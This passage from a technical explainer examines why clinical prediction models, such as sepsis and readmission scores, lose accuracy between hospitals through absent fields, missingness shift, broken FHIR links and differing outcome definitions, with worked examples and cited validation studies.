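| 4 for everybody | 11.9% | An alert for every patient |

If lactate is the model's only predictor, no default value can replace an absent lactate field, because every patient would get the same predicted risk and the AUROC would be 0.5. A default used for occasional missing results would misjudge only some of the patients without a result, but one used for the whole field misjudges every patient with a high lactate. The software reports no error, because the column exists and contains a plausible number.

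Checking the average risk would reveal a problem but would not fix it. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 900 have a lactate of 1 and 100 have a lactate of 6. If the model is right, about 53 of the 1,000 have sepsis. With the default value it predicts 29, so the O/E ratio is 1.8. The hospital could raise the intercept from −4 until the model predicted 53 cases. The model would then predict a risk of 5.3% for every patient, and there would still be no alert for the 100 patients whose risk is 27%.

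A sepsis alert that never goes off might eventually make somebody suspicious, but the fault is harder to notice in a model with more predictors. The earlier example also included age, with log-odds of −6 + 0.04 × age + 0.5 × lactate. With a default lactate of 1, this model sends an alert for every patient aged 83 or over and for nobody younger. Staff would see alerts for some elderly patients, a few of whom would have sepsis, and might well conclude that the model was working.

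### Missingness shift

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, worked with a regional American healthcare provider that had tested 121,329 adults for COVID-19 and recorded only 40.5% of them as vaccinated. According to national data, between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or a football stadium, without the provider being told. If the tested adults were typical of the region, between 59% and 84% of those not recorded as vaccinated had in fact been vaccinated.

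If a provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the share of patients marked as vaccinated would jump immediately, although nobody's health had changed. Zhou and colleagues call such a change missingness shift. It can also occur when a model moves from a hospital that doesn't ask the question to one that does.

In their formal set-up, every patient has true predictors and an outcome, and the hospital records

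recorded value = true value × ξ

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is 1 if the fact reached the record and 0 if it did not. Each predictor has its own ξ. A missing fact therefore appears as a zero. The two hospitals have the same kinds of patients, with the same relationship between true predictors and outcome, and differ only in how ξ comes about. The development hospital has records and outcomes, while the receiving hospital has only records. The task is to find the prediction with the smallest average squared error on the receiving hospital's records, gaps included.

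Whether the old model still works depends on whether missing values are marked as missing. In an invented example, 80% of patients are vaccinated, and 2% of vaccinated patients and 10% of the others become severely ill. Hospital A does not learn the vaccination status of half its patients, and hospital B does not learn it for 5% of its patients, in both cases at random.

| Entry in the record | Risk at hospital A | Risk at hospital B |
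|---|---|---|
| **Gaps visible** | | |
| Vaccinated | 2% | 2% |
| Not vaccinated | 10% | 10% |
| Unknown | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| **Gaps hidden** | | |
| Vaccinated | 2% | 2% |
| Not vaccinated, or unknown | 4.7% | 8.7% |

With visible gaps, each entry carries the same risk at both hospitals, and only the number of patients with each entry differs. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and they have well-tried methods for it. Zhou and colleagues prove that it holds whenever the gaps are completely random or depend only on predictors that both hospitals always record. Let c stand for those predictors. The risk for a given record is

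P(outcome | record, ξ) = [P(ξ | c) × P(outcome and compatible true values)] / [P(ξ | c) × P(compatible true values)]

where "compatible" covers all true values that could lie behind this record. The hospital's recording habits enter only through P(ξ | c), which cancels. The hospitals share everything that is left.

When hospitals record missing values as zeros, a zero can mean either a true "no" or a missing answer, and the proportion of each differs between hospitals. A model from hospital A would give patients marked "not vaccinated" at hospital B a risk of 4.7%, a little over half the correct figure.

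Seeing which values are missing is not always enough either. Suppose doctors at one hospital skip the lactate test when a patient looks well, while another hospital lacks results only when the analyser fails. A blank then indicates low risk at the first hospital but gives no information about risk at the second. Stokes and colleagues show that the proof does not hold in such cases, where values are missing not at random and for different reasons at each hospital. They also found large regional differences in missing data in eICU, a database of American intensive care units. More than 30 of the 57 predictors had no missing values in the Northeast, compared with fewer than five in the South. They suspect that policies and procedures at least partly explain these differences.

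One solution is to fill in the missing values separately at each hospital and then adjust for the remaining differences, but this relies on recovering the true values. If a value's size determines whether anyone records it, recovering the true values is impossible without assumptions about the unrecorded ones.

### Correlated predictors

An absent field can do more damage than the loss of its own information, because the model's other weights depended on it. Zhou and colleagues demonstrate this with two correlated predictors:

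x₁ = noise

x₂ = a × x₁ + noise

y = b × x₁ + c × x₂ + noise

The noise terms are separate, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The development hospital records both predictors, but the receiving hospital lacks x₁ and stores a zero in its place.

Suppose a = −3, b = 3 and c = 1. The development hospital's model predicts 3x₁ + x₂. Because x₂ already contains −3x₁, the two x₁ terms cancel, and the outcome y is the sum of two noise terms, with a variance of 2. At the receiving hospital, x₁ is always entered as zero, so the unchanged model predicts x₂ alone. Its error is y − x₂ = 3x₁ + noise, which has a mean square of 9 + 1 = 10.

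| Prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Original model with both predictors | 1 |
| Unchanged model with x₁ set to zero | 10 |
| The mean outcome for everybody | 2 |
| Best refitted model, 0.1 × x₂ | 1.9 |

The unchanged model does five times worse than a guess that ignores the patient's data. The problem is the weight on x₂ rather than the zero substituted for x₁, which is also the average of x₁. A weight of 1 was right when x₁ was available to offset it, but without x₁ the best weight is ab/(a² + 1) + c = 0.1.

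A diabetes model might add risk for body weight and subtract some for height, because tall people weigh more without being fatter. If the receiving hospital has no height field and fills in the average height, the model will overestimate risk for tall, thin patients and underestimate it for short, heavy ones.

If x₁ and x₂ were uncorrelated (a = 0), the unchanged model would also have an error of 10, but no model using x₂ alone could do better, and guessing the mean would give an error of 11. Refitting is worthwhile here because the predictors are correlated. Zhou and colleagues also prove that the unchanged model can do arbitrarily worse than guessing the mean. Their proof uses extreme values, though, and even in this example the correlation is −0.95, stronger than one would expect between most pairs of clinical predictors.

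### A correction for hidden gaps

To correct a model for hidden gaps, one would like to know how often each hospital misses a fact, but the records do not reveal this. If 25% of patients have a mark, perhaps 25% are vaccinated and the hospital knows about all of them, or perhaps 50% are and it knows about half. Zhou and colleagues noticed that a ratio is enough. If both hospitals have the same true vaccination rate, then

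ρ = share of non-zero entries at the receiving hospital / share at the development hospital

shows how much more completely the receiving hospital records vaccination. An intake form that raised the marked share from 40.5% to 81% would give ρ = 2, whatever the true rate.

Random gaps weaken the measured association between a predictor and the outcome in proportion to the share of facts that go missing. Multiplying the development hospital's association by ρ therefore gives the association that the receiving hospital would see if it had outcomes. For a linear model, the corrected weights are

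β = M⁻¹ × (ρ ⊙ v)

Here v holds the average product of each recorded predictor with the outcome at the development hospital, and ⊙ means that each entry is multiplied by its own ρ. The matrix M holds the average products of pairs of recorded predictors at the receiving hospital, which can compute them without outcome data. Zhou and colleagues write the ratio ρ as 1 − r. Their printed formula uses r instead, but their derivation leads to 1 − r, so a programmer should use 1 − r.

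A simpler method works for any type of model if every predictor is missing more often at the receiving hospital than in the development data. The developer deletes values from the development data at random until each predictor's share of missing values matches the receiving hospital's, then retrains the model. If the receiving hospital doesn't record a field at all, the developer deletes the whole column, which amounts to retraining without that predictor.

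The correction makes strong assumptions. Patients must be alike at both hospitals, and values must be missing completely at random, at a constant rate for each predictor. The development hospital must have recorded every outcome and, at least some of the time, every predictor. Applying the correction also requires access to that hospital's data, or at least to the averages in v.

In simulations that met these assumptions, when two predictors duplicated each other, the unchanged linear model had an error of 1.26 times the variance of the outcome, which is worse than always predicting the mean. The correction reduced the error to 0.19 times the variance, close to the 0.18 of a model trained on the receiving hospital's own outcomes.

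It did not work on real data. Zhou and colleagues predicted death within 48 hours at two eICU hospitals, with about 3,000 and 2,700 patients.

| AUROC at the receiving hospital | Second hospital's model at the first | First hospital's model at the second |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.593 | 0.576 |
| Corrected with the formula | 0.540 | 0.556 |
| Corrected by blanking out entries | 0.555 | 0.511 |
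| Trained on the receiving hospital's outcomes | 0.713 | 0.601 |

The formula also roughly tripled the squared error in both directions. Zhou and colleagues say the assumptions probably failed, since the hospitals treated different patients and doctors choose tests according to a patient's condition. They think the method would suit a sudden clerical change at one hospital, such as the new intake form. That seems right, but most transfers of a model between hospitals don't fit that description.

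*MIRRAMS* (2025) trains models on data with simulated gaps to prepare them for patterns of missing data that nobody has seen yet. The models can perform worse if the simulated gaps differ too much from the real ones.

### Why a "missing" indicator may not help

An obvious remedy is to tell the model that lactate is missing. The developer adds a predictor that is 1 when there is no lactate value and 0 otherwise:

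log-odds of sepsis = −4 + 0.5 × lactate + d × missing

If the development hospital measured lactate in every patient, the missingness indicator was 0 throughout the training data. The term d × missing was therefore 0 whatever the value of d, so a weight of 3 fits the data exactly as well as a weight of −3. Most software will drop the column or set d to zero. At the receiving hospital the indicator is 1 for every patient, but the training data contain no information about how that relates to risk. Covariate shift methods also fail here because they need at least some development patients who resemble those at the receiving hospital.

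Even a well-chosen d would have the same effect as raising the −4, and it would not change the weights of the other predictors. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the weight of x₂ had to fall from 1 to 0.1. An indicator alone cannot do this. Changing the weight requires a model fitted without the missing predictor, or one that averages over its possible values.

If the development hospital lacked lactate for some patients, d has a meaning, but it may not be the right one at the new hospital. Groenwold tested this with artificial data on 20,000 people, about 34% of whom had the outcome. One predictor was missing for about half of the 20,000, mostly people at lower risk. Groenwold fitted a model with a missing indicator and applied it to another 20,000 people under four recording practices.

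| Who has the predictor measured in the new data | C-statistic | Predicted minus true risk, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly people at higher risk, as in development | 0.699 | −0.4 percentage points |
| Everybody | 0.663 | +10.4 points |
| A random half | 0.541 | −2.4 points |
| Nobody | 0.500 | −15.1 points |

When measurement practice stayed the same, the model did even better than one developed and tested on complete data, which reached 0.663, because the missing values contained information about a second risk factor that nobody had recorded. When the field was absent, the model assigned everyone the risk of the unmeasured people in the development data, about 20%. This was far too low for a group that also included all the high-risk people.

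The meaning of a missing value can also change within one hospital. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections at a hospital in Leuven, gives the example of nurses who must tick a box for routine checks because their performance reviews depend on it. Once every nurse ticks the box, it no longer shows which patients they were worried about. Groenwold describes how the model itself can have a similar effect, because doctors who know that a test is used in a risk score may start ordering that test for different patients.

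### How local decisions enter the data

*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) gives a causal explanation of why such signals occur throughout hospital data. A disease has causes and effects. For example, an infection can lead to sepsis, which deprives tissues of oxygen. Hospitals rarely observe these causes and effects directly. They record laboratory results, images, notes and billing codes, each of which exists because somebody decided to make that observation at that time.

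The decision to measure a predictor can depend on the illness, earlier results, the hospital's routines and circumstances that may never be recorded, such as which team took the patient on. Data differ between hospitals both because the causes of disease vary with the local population and because staff decide what to measure, when and how. A model that predicts from the recorded observations reflects both effects. Given enough data, it can learn what a weekend test, or one ordered by a particular doctor, implies about the patient.

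Lasko and colleagues disagree with researchers who call these signals shortcuts and regard them as a kind of cheating. They point out that a radiologist also wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and uses the answer to interpret the image. They argue that removing any information that the other predictors do not duplicate must make a model less accurate. Local practice affects nearly everything in a hospital record, so they warn that removing all the information it affects could be "disastrous".

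They give no measurements to support this, and the loss of accuracy depends on where one measures it. In Groenwold's simulation, the information in missing values raised the C-statistic as long as recording habits stayed the same. When measurement became random, the same model ranked people little better than chance. So removing such a signal may well reduce accuracy at the development hospital and still improve predictions at a receiving hospital with different recording habits.

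Lasko and colleagues would rather keep the information and split the model in two. Each hospital would train its own process model to estimate the patient's underlying state from the data it records. All hospitals would use the same disease model to compute the risk from that state. They cite a system for retinal scans whose error rate rose from 5.5% to 46% on a different type of scanner. Its developers split the system into one part that identified layers of tissue and another that recognised disease in them. After they retrained only the tissue part for the new scanner, the error rate fell to 3%.

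In that case the developers knew which underlying facts they needed, and people could label them on the scans. Doing the same for sepsis is harder. Lasko and colleagues knew of no full implementation for general hospital records, though they expected good estimates if a hospital records enough other variables. A hospital without lactate would have to estimate the shortage of oxygen from signs such as blood pressure and breathing rate. Two patients who differed only in their lactate would still get the same risk estimate.

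## Missing links between records

A hospital can record every fact a prediction model needs without recording the links between them. A sepsis model, for example, may need a positive bacterial culture linked to its specimen, because bacteria in the blood are far more alarming than the same bacteria in urine. Other predictors depend on which hospital stay a diagnosis belongs to, whether a nurse gave the drug that a doctor ordered, or which test order produced a result. FHIR stores these relations as links.

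| What the model needs to know | Link in FHIR | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Which stay a diagnosis belongs to | Condition.encounter, or Encounter.diagnosis in the other direction | No |
| Whether the patient received an ordered drug | MedicationAdministration.request | No |
| Which stay a dose belongs to | MedicationAdministration.context | No |
| Which specimen a result came from | Observation.specimen | No |
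| Which order a result answers | Observation.basedOn | No |

HL7's *Resource MedicationAdministration* requires the patient, drug, time and status of a dose, but the links to the order and the stay are optional. The required fields are enough for the predictor "received an antibiotic today", but "hours between order and first dose" also needs the order. One status value is "not-done", so a program that doesn't check the status will count doses that nobody gave.

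National profiles do not always close these gaps. The American profile for diagnoses made at a visit, defined in HL7's *Definitions for the us-core-condition-encounter-diagnosis resource profile*, requires a diagnosis code and the label "encounter-diagnosis". The link to the Encounter is "must support" but not required, so a hospital can send a diagnosis labelled as coming from a visit without identifying the visit.

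### Empty links

Suppose a program has to count the diagnoses from the current stay. If it searches for Conditions that point to the current Encounter, it will miss every Condition with an empty link. If all the links are empty, the count is 0, which is a hidden absence. If the program instead collects all the patient's Conditions, it will find the unlinked diagnoses, but also those from every earlier stay.

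Some links are filled in but unusable, so counting empty links would not reveal them. A FHIR link can hold the address of the other record, an identifier such as a visit number, or just a text description. HL7 warns that servers cannot be expected to follow a link that holds only an identifier, so a search that has to pass through such a link will fail.

Developers can also lose links by leaving them out of their own requests. Under the draft rules in HL7's *Bulk Data Access IG*, a developer can ask for selected elements of each record, and the server should then leave out any optional element not on the list. Someone who asks only for the code and date of each diagnosis will not get the link to the hospital stay.

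### Links to records outside the export

A link that is correct in the hospital's own system can point to a record that is missing from the exported files. If a developer requests only records changed since 1 January, the export may include a diagnosis that a doctor edited in January but omit the Encounter it links to, because that Encounter last changed in December. The draft rules allow the server to add the older Encounter but do not require it. In Jones and colleagues' tests, one hospital's bulk export contained diagnoses but no Encounters.

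A program that joins the diagnosis table to the stay table usually drops rows without a match, including diagnoses that point to a missing Encounter. These diagnoses are still more useful than diagnoses with empty links, because those that point to the same missing Encounter belong to the same stay, even if nobody can look up when it began or whether it was an emergency visit.

Some records are several links away from the patient. In the American vaccine study, the exchange network fetched only the records that pointed to the patient and the records those pointed to. Deady and colleagues suspect that this is why some addresses were missing. For example, an Encounter might point to an emergency wing, which points to the hospital, and only the hospital's record has the address.

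HL7 notes that clinical record systems typically make sure that every link has a target, while the software that passes data between systems often does not. Google Cloud's FHIR store rejects a new record that points to a missing one in the same store, but customers can turn this check off (*FHIR referential integrity*). Oracle's software never checks links to other servers (*Validating references and referential integrity*).

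Validating individual records does little to reveal missing data. *Implementing Taiwan National Health Insurance Quality Indicators as Clinical Quality Language* (2026) describes an export for 88 patients in which all 2,317 records passed FHIR's structural checks, but only 20 of 39 quality measures could run because diagnoses, observations and some data on the type of encounter were unavailable.

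### Links in the opposite direction

HL7 defines each link in one direction, but for diagnoses it provides a link each way. In American data, a Condition points to its Encounter, whereas in the German profile the Encounter lists its diagnoses, as *fhircrackr* (Palm, Meineke and colleagues, 2023) explains. A program that looks for Conditions pointing to the current Encounter could therefore find none at a German hospital, even if the hospital's data are complete.

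This is the easiest of the three failures to repair, because no information is missing. A program can read the list of diagnoses in each Encounter and write the matching stay next to each diagnosis. FHIR servers can also search links backwards, but someone who has only the exported files must build an index from diagnoses to Encounters. The fhircrackr package, which turns FHIR records into tables, puts all of an Encounter's diagnoses in a single cell by default, so the analyst has to split them into rows first.

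The direction of the links also determines whether an export shows that a diagnosis is missing. If an Encounter links to four diagnoses and the export contains only three, the fourth link points to nothing, which shows that a record is missing. If the diagnoses link to the Encounter instead, the fourth diagnosis and its link are both lost. *Rare Diseases in Hospital Information Systems* warns that a standard completeness measure cannot detect such a loss, because it checks for gaps only within the records received.

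### A readmission model without its links

Consider an invented model that predicts at discharge whether a patient will return within 30 days. It adds 0.15 to the log-odds for each diagnosis from the current stay:

log-odds of readmission = −2.2 + 0.15 × diagnoses in this stay

Patient A has 3 diagnoses from this stay and 9 from earlier years. The 3 current diagnoses should add 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 to the log-odds. If the links are missing and the program counts all 12, it adds 1.80, which makes the odds e^1.35, or about 3.9, times their correct value. If it drops the unlinked diagnoses, it adds 0, and the odds are e^(−0.45), or about 0.64, times their correct value. Patient B has 6 diagnoses from this stay and no earlier ones, so counting every diagnosis causes no error.

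| Diagnoses that the program counts | Risk for patient A | Risk for patient B |
|---|---|---|
| This stay only (correct) | 15% | 21% |
| All on record | 40% | 21% |
| None, because the links are empty | 10% | 10% |

Counting all diagnoses, including the unlinked ones, reverses the order of the two patients. The error grows with the length of a patient's record, so it is largest for people the hospital has treated for years and zero for new patients. Changing the intercept can't correct the error for long-term patients without introducing one for new patients. Dropping the unlinked diagnoses instead has the same effect as not having the field.

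Real records can be much longer than patient A's. Across the 11 organisations that Deady and colleagues studied, the average number of visit diagnoses per patient ranged from 41 to 331. Counting 41 diagnoses in this model would give a risk of 98%. Staff would probably notice that error, but they are more likely to miss the error for a patient with 9 old diagnoses.

### Information from the future

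A missing link can also make a model look better than it is. A developer testing a model on old records has to remove everything that doctors did not yet know at the time of the prediction. This requires dates, and diagnoses often lack dates of their own. In the vaccine study, Epic's interface did not support onset or recording dates for visit diagnoses, so their timing had to come from the linked Encounter. Without that link, a developer cannot tell whether a diagnosis was made before or after the prediction.

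Suppose a model is meant to predict at admission whether a patient will develop sepsis. Of 100 past patients, 20 developed it, and staff entered a sepsis code for 15 of them at discharge. If the program includes undated, unlinked diagnoses, a model that uses only this code would have an AUROC of 0.88 on the old records. New patients don't have the code yet at admission, so the model would rank them no better than chance.

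A working link only partly solves this problem, because it gives the dates of the stay but not the hour of the diagnosis. HL7 notes that something can belong to an encounter even if it began after the encounter officially ended. The computer system often generates the date of recording, so that date may not show when a doctor first knew about the disease. A cautious developer could use only diagnoses from earlier stays, but the readmission model would then lose its only predictor.

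### Mislabelled outcomes

The outcome, like the predictors, can depend on links between records. A readmission is a stay that begins soon after another ended, so the program must know which Encounters make up each stay. FHIR has an optional link from an Encounter to the one that contains it. If this link is missing, a move from the ward to intensive care can look like a discharge followed by a readmission.

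Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients, and the model correctly predicts that 150 will return. If the program that counts readmissions also includes 60 internal moves, the hospital will see 210 readmissions and calculate an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 1.4. It might then raise all the predicted risks, even though the error is in the labels.

*Visits & Macrovisits in N3C* (Leese, 2023) describes this kind of fragmentation in the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), an American database that held 1.3 billion visits from 76 sites in April 2023. Some sites intentionally split inpatient and intensive care stays into a series of zero-day visits. Using raw visits can also produce undercounts. EHRIntelligence reports that researchers undercounted severe COVID-19 cases when they used the raw inpatient visits to identify hospitalisations. Labels based on those visits would have marked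 some severe cases as mild in a model's training or test data.

### How often links fail

Measurements of how often links between patient records are missing are hard to find. Deady and colleagues report that most visit diagnoses were linked to an Encounter with start and end dates, but the organisations they studied had volunteered and may not be typical.

AINPI, a website that analyses the American national directory of healthcare providers, checked the directory's April 2026 release and found that none of its 17.0 million links pointed to a missing record. But only 3.0% of the 5 million "Endpoint" records, which describe electronic connections, had a link to the organisation that manages them. The directory contains no patient records, so these rates are weak evidence about hospital data, but they show why a hospital should count empty links and broken links separately.

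Cumulus is the software behind the data-quality measures that SMART Health IT asks hospitals to submit. One of its measures checks whether links have a target, and another checks whether the target is valid. Results on these measures from many hospitals would be much more informative than the directory.

None of these studies measured a prediction model's accuracy before and after removing links from a data set, so there is little direct evidence of how much accuracy a model loses when links are missing. The invented examples show how large the errors can be but don't establish their typical size.

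### Matching by date

When a record's link to a hospital stay is empty, the record can often be assigned to the stay whose dates contain it. However, Löbe and colleagues found laboratory values dated after the end of the patient's stay. Such dates may be correct, because hospitals define encounters differently and an outpatient case can become an inpatient one partway through.

Suppose a patient is in hospital from 1 to 5 May and again from 7 to 12 May. A nurse takes blood on 5 May, and the laboratory issues the result on 8 May. Matching by the date of the result assigns it to the second stay instead of the first. Extending each stay by three days leaves the match ambiguous, because 8 May then falls in both. The date on the specimen would identify the correct stay, but only if the result is still linked to the specimen.

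Drug orders have a similar problem. A program can match a dose to an order for the same drug at about the same time, but if a doctor ordered the same antibiotic twice that day, the choice between the two orders is a guess. An order with no matching dose is also ambiguous, because the nurse may not have given the drug or the hospital may not have released the record.

A missing link cannot be reliably filled in by following other links. When a dose points to an order and the order points to an Encounter, HL7 explicitly says that the order's link does not carry over to the dose. For example, a doctor in the emergency department may order an antibiotic that a nurse gives on the ward, under a different Encounter.

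A program can weight each diagnosis by the probability that it belongs to this stay, instead of assigning it to a single stay. Suppose that, based on the dates, the probability is 80% for each of patient A's 3 current diagnoses and 10% for each of the 9 old ones. The expected count is 3 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.1 = 3.3, which gives a risk of 15%, very close to the correct value. But these probabilities have to be estimated from records with known links, and a hospital that has never stored the links has no such records.

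### Merging encounters into stays

Leese and colleagues repaired fragmented hospital stays by merging related encounters from 75 sites into composite "macrovisits", according to a summary of their paper by the RECOVER Initiative, an American research programme on long COVID. A diagnosis then needs to be linked only to the whole stay, so it matters less which fragment it was attached to.

They preferred this to correcting the data at each hospital because different studies need different definitions of a stay, as EHRIntelligence explains. That flexibility is useful, but it makes the result depend on the merging rule. If the rule joins all encounters less than two days apart, a patient who goes home on Monday and returns very ill on Tuesday has one long stay and no readmission. If the rule allows no gap at all, a delay in recording a transfer can create a readmission that never happened. The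 choice of rule therefore changes the outcome a readmission model predicts, so the receiving hospital should use the developers' rule.

### Graph models

Knorr and colleagues describe a FHIR record as a directed graph, in which records are the nodes and links are the edges. A graph model uses this structure directly instead of first reducing it to a table. It represents each record as a list of numbers and updates these using the linked records. For a hospital stay, one such step might be

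new stay = f(A × stay + B × sum of linked diagnoses)

where training sets the weights in A and B, and f is a fixed non-linear function. The model can still run if a link is missing, because the sum simply has fewer terms. But running without an error is not the same as giving the right answer. If one of patient A's three links is missing, the sum loses a third of the diagnoses. Using an average instead of a sum makes the model less sensitive to a lost link, but an average alone cannot distinguish three similar diagnoses from six.

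Developers can delete some links at random during training so that the model learns to rely less on any one of them. This should help when a few links are missing at the receiving hospital. If every link between diagnoses and stays is missing, the model can connect them only through other paths, such as the link from each diagnosis to the patient. Those paths again mix current diagnoses with old ones.

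Language models can also follow links by writing their own queries. Knorr and colleagues trained a fairly small one to answer clinicians' questions about real hospital records in FHIR format. Its accuracy on 424 test questions rose from 20% to 77%, compared with 59% for the best of the larger models they tested without this training. Most of the remaining errors involved following links from one type of record to another, such as from a prescription to the separate record that names the drug. Knorr and colleagues also warn that a query with the wrong type of link can return an empty result without an error message, and a program could easily take this to mean that the patient never received the drug.

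## How much performance models lose between hospitals

When researchers test a clinical prediction model at a new hospital, its AUROC usually falls by a few hundredths, and its calibration often worsens more. Missing fields probably cause part of the loss, but their effect is hard to separate from the effects of differences in patients and in what the recorded data mean.

### Intensive care models before 2024

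Much of the older evidence comes from intensive care. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine learning models that warn when a patient is about to deteriorate. Only 84 tested the model at a hospital that supplied none of the training data, where the AUROC was on average 0.037 lower. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The largest fall was 0.391, which would take a model with an AUROC of 0.89 to about 0.5, no better than chance.

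The average probably understates how much performance models lose. Researchers who plan to test a model elsewhere may build it with that in mind, so models never tested elsewhere could well do worse. Some failures also don't show up in the AUROC. In a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, the models' AUROCs dropped only mildly at a new hospital, but on a score that rewarded timely warnings, they did worse than making no predictions. Of the 84 studies, 70 used eICU or MIMIC (a database from a single American hospital), so the review provides little evidence about moves between other hospitals.

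When a model performs better at a new hospital, the likely reason is that the patients there are easier to rank. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore recommend also training a model on the new hospital's own data, as a benchmark. If a transferred model falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and a local one also reaches only 0.75, the transfer did not reduce performance. But the benchmark does not reveal performance lost to missing fields. A local model at a hospital that doesn't record lactate can't use it either, so the comparison makes the lost information look like a difference between patients.

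The loss also depends heavily on which hospitals are involved. Researchers used eICU data on 70,126 stays at 179 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015 to predict death in hospital from 14 predictors, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. They transferred logistic regressions among the ten hospitals with the most stays, using equal numbers of patients from each. The median loss of AUROC was only 0.018, but models from the largest hospital, where the death rate was much lower than at the other nine, lost a median of 0.087. Predicted risks were too extreme, with a median calibration slope of 0.85 at the receiving hospitals.

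When the researchers pooled hospitals into four regions and moved models between regions, the median loss fell to 0.001 and the slope rose to 0.97. Variety in the training data may explain this, but the regional models were also trained on about three times as many patients. The study cannot show the effect of absent fields, because the researchers filled every missing value with the average across all hospitals, so even a hospital that never recorded a predictor would have had a value for every patient.

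### Seven databases in one format

Converting all the data to OMOP does not stop models from losing performance between hospitals. In *Can we develop real-world prognostic models using observational healthcare data?* (2025), Reps, Rijnbeek and Ryan built 475 logistic regressions on seven OMOP databases to predict nine conditions, including heart attack, stroke and appendicitis, over the following year.

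For each condition, the team varied the database, the population and the outcome definition. The populations included people making their first healthcare visit of 2017 and people getting a flu vaccine. One definition of a heart attack accepted any matching diagnosis code, while another required a code from an inpatient stay. The team then applied each model to every data set for the same condition, more than 50 in all, and compared its performance with that of the model trained on that data set. The main results come from the 237 models whose training data contained more than 1,000 patients with the outcome.

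| What changed | Ranking of patients (AUROC) | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Population only | Generally stable | Unstable |
| Outcome definition only | Generally stable | Unstable |
| Database, with or without the others | Unstable | Unstable |

Reps and colleagues judged stability from scatter plots and did not report an average loss. Some people may appear in several populations from the same database, which would make the results in the first row look better than they should. Reps and colleagues also did not recalibrate any model, and recalibration might have corrected some of the errors in predicted risk.

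Judging by the table, something about the database seems to affect ranking more than the choice of population or definition does. But as the team points out, a new database differs in its patients, in what its data mean and in which predictors are available, and the experiment does not separate these effects. Nearly all of the more than 19,000 predictors were also yes-or-no entries for recorded codes, so a field missing from a database looks the same as a "no". Several of the seven databases hold insurance claims, which probably differ more from hospital records than two hospitals' records differ from each other.

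An earlier test of a COVID-19 risk score in the same research network had a similar problem. *Implementation of the COVID-19 Vulnerability Index Across an International Network* says that the developers' predictor definitions may not have suited every database and that this may explain some of the drop in performance, but it does not measure how much.

### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known example of a model that performed worse at a new hospital is Epic's sepsis model, which was released in 2018 and adopted by hundreds of American hospitals. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers in Michigan measured 0.63 when they tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. At a commonly used threshold, the model detected a third of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

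Part of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases by their billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded warnings that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis". Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's objection that the study skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

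A later study shows how much the definition of sepsis can affect a model's measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts and scored the same predictions against three definitions. The AUROC was 0.85 with the definition used for national surveillance, 0.89 with Sepsis-3, on which the model was trained, and 0.94 with the definition used for hospital quality reporting. This 0.09 range is more than twice the average loss in the intensive care review, even though the hospitals and data fields stayed the same.

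This seems to contradict Reps and colleagues, who found that the outcome definition hardly affected ranking, but the two studies made different comparisons. Reps and colleagues compared each model with one trained for the new definition. If a definition picks out cases that are easier to recognise, both models improve and the gap between them stays small. Dutta and colleagues compared raw AUROCs, as most people do when they compare a hospital's result with the vendor's.

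Differences in hospitals' patients explain some of the remaining variation. A 2023 study of the first version of the Epic sepsis model covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUROCs for this version range from 0.47 to 0.83.

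The 0.47 figure counts only predictions made before any sign that doctors were planning treatment. Counting all predictions up to the onset of sepsis gave an AUROC of 0.62. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) argues from this case that a result that includes doctors' responses does not show how well a model performs without them. The model's first version used antibiotics as a predictor, so it would also lose information about doctors' responses at a hospital whose data feed lacks drug orders.

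The second version of Epic's sepsis model uses a different method, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Hospitals can also tune it on their own data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems that had each tuned it first.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
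|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The first version reached only 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. The improvement is large, but every site had tuned the new version, so nobody knows how well it would have done without tuning. The second row also matters in practice, because Michigan would catch far fewer than 60% of cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37.

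The last row is the clearest sign in these studies of how much a missing predictor reduces performance. Epic advises against using the model's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no result, so the AUROCs do not count them. If these patients are counted as missed, the share of sepsis cases that the model catches falls from 60% to about 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory. All four sites measure the blood count, but some get the result sooner than others.

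### Deep learning and simpler models

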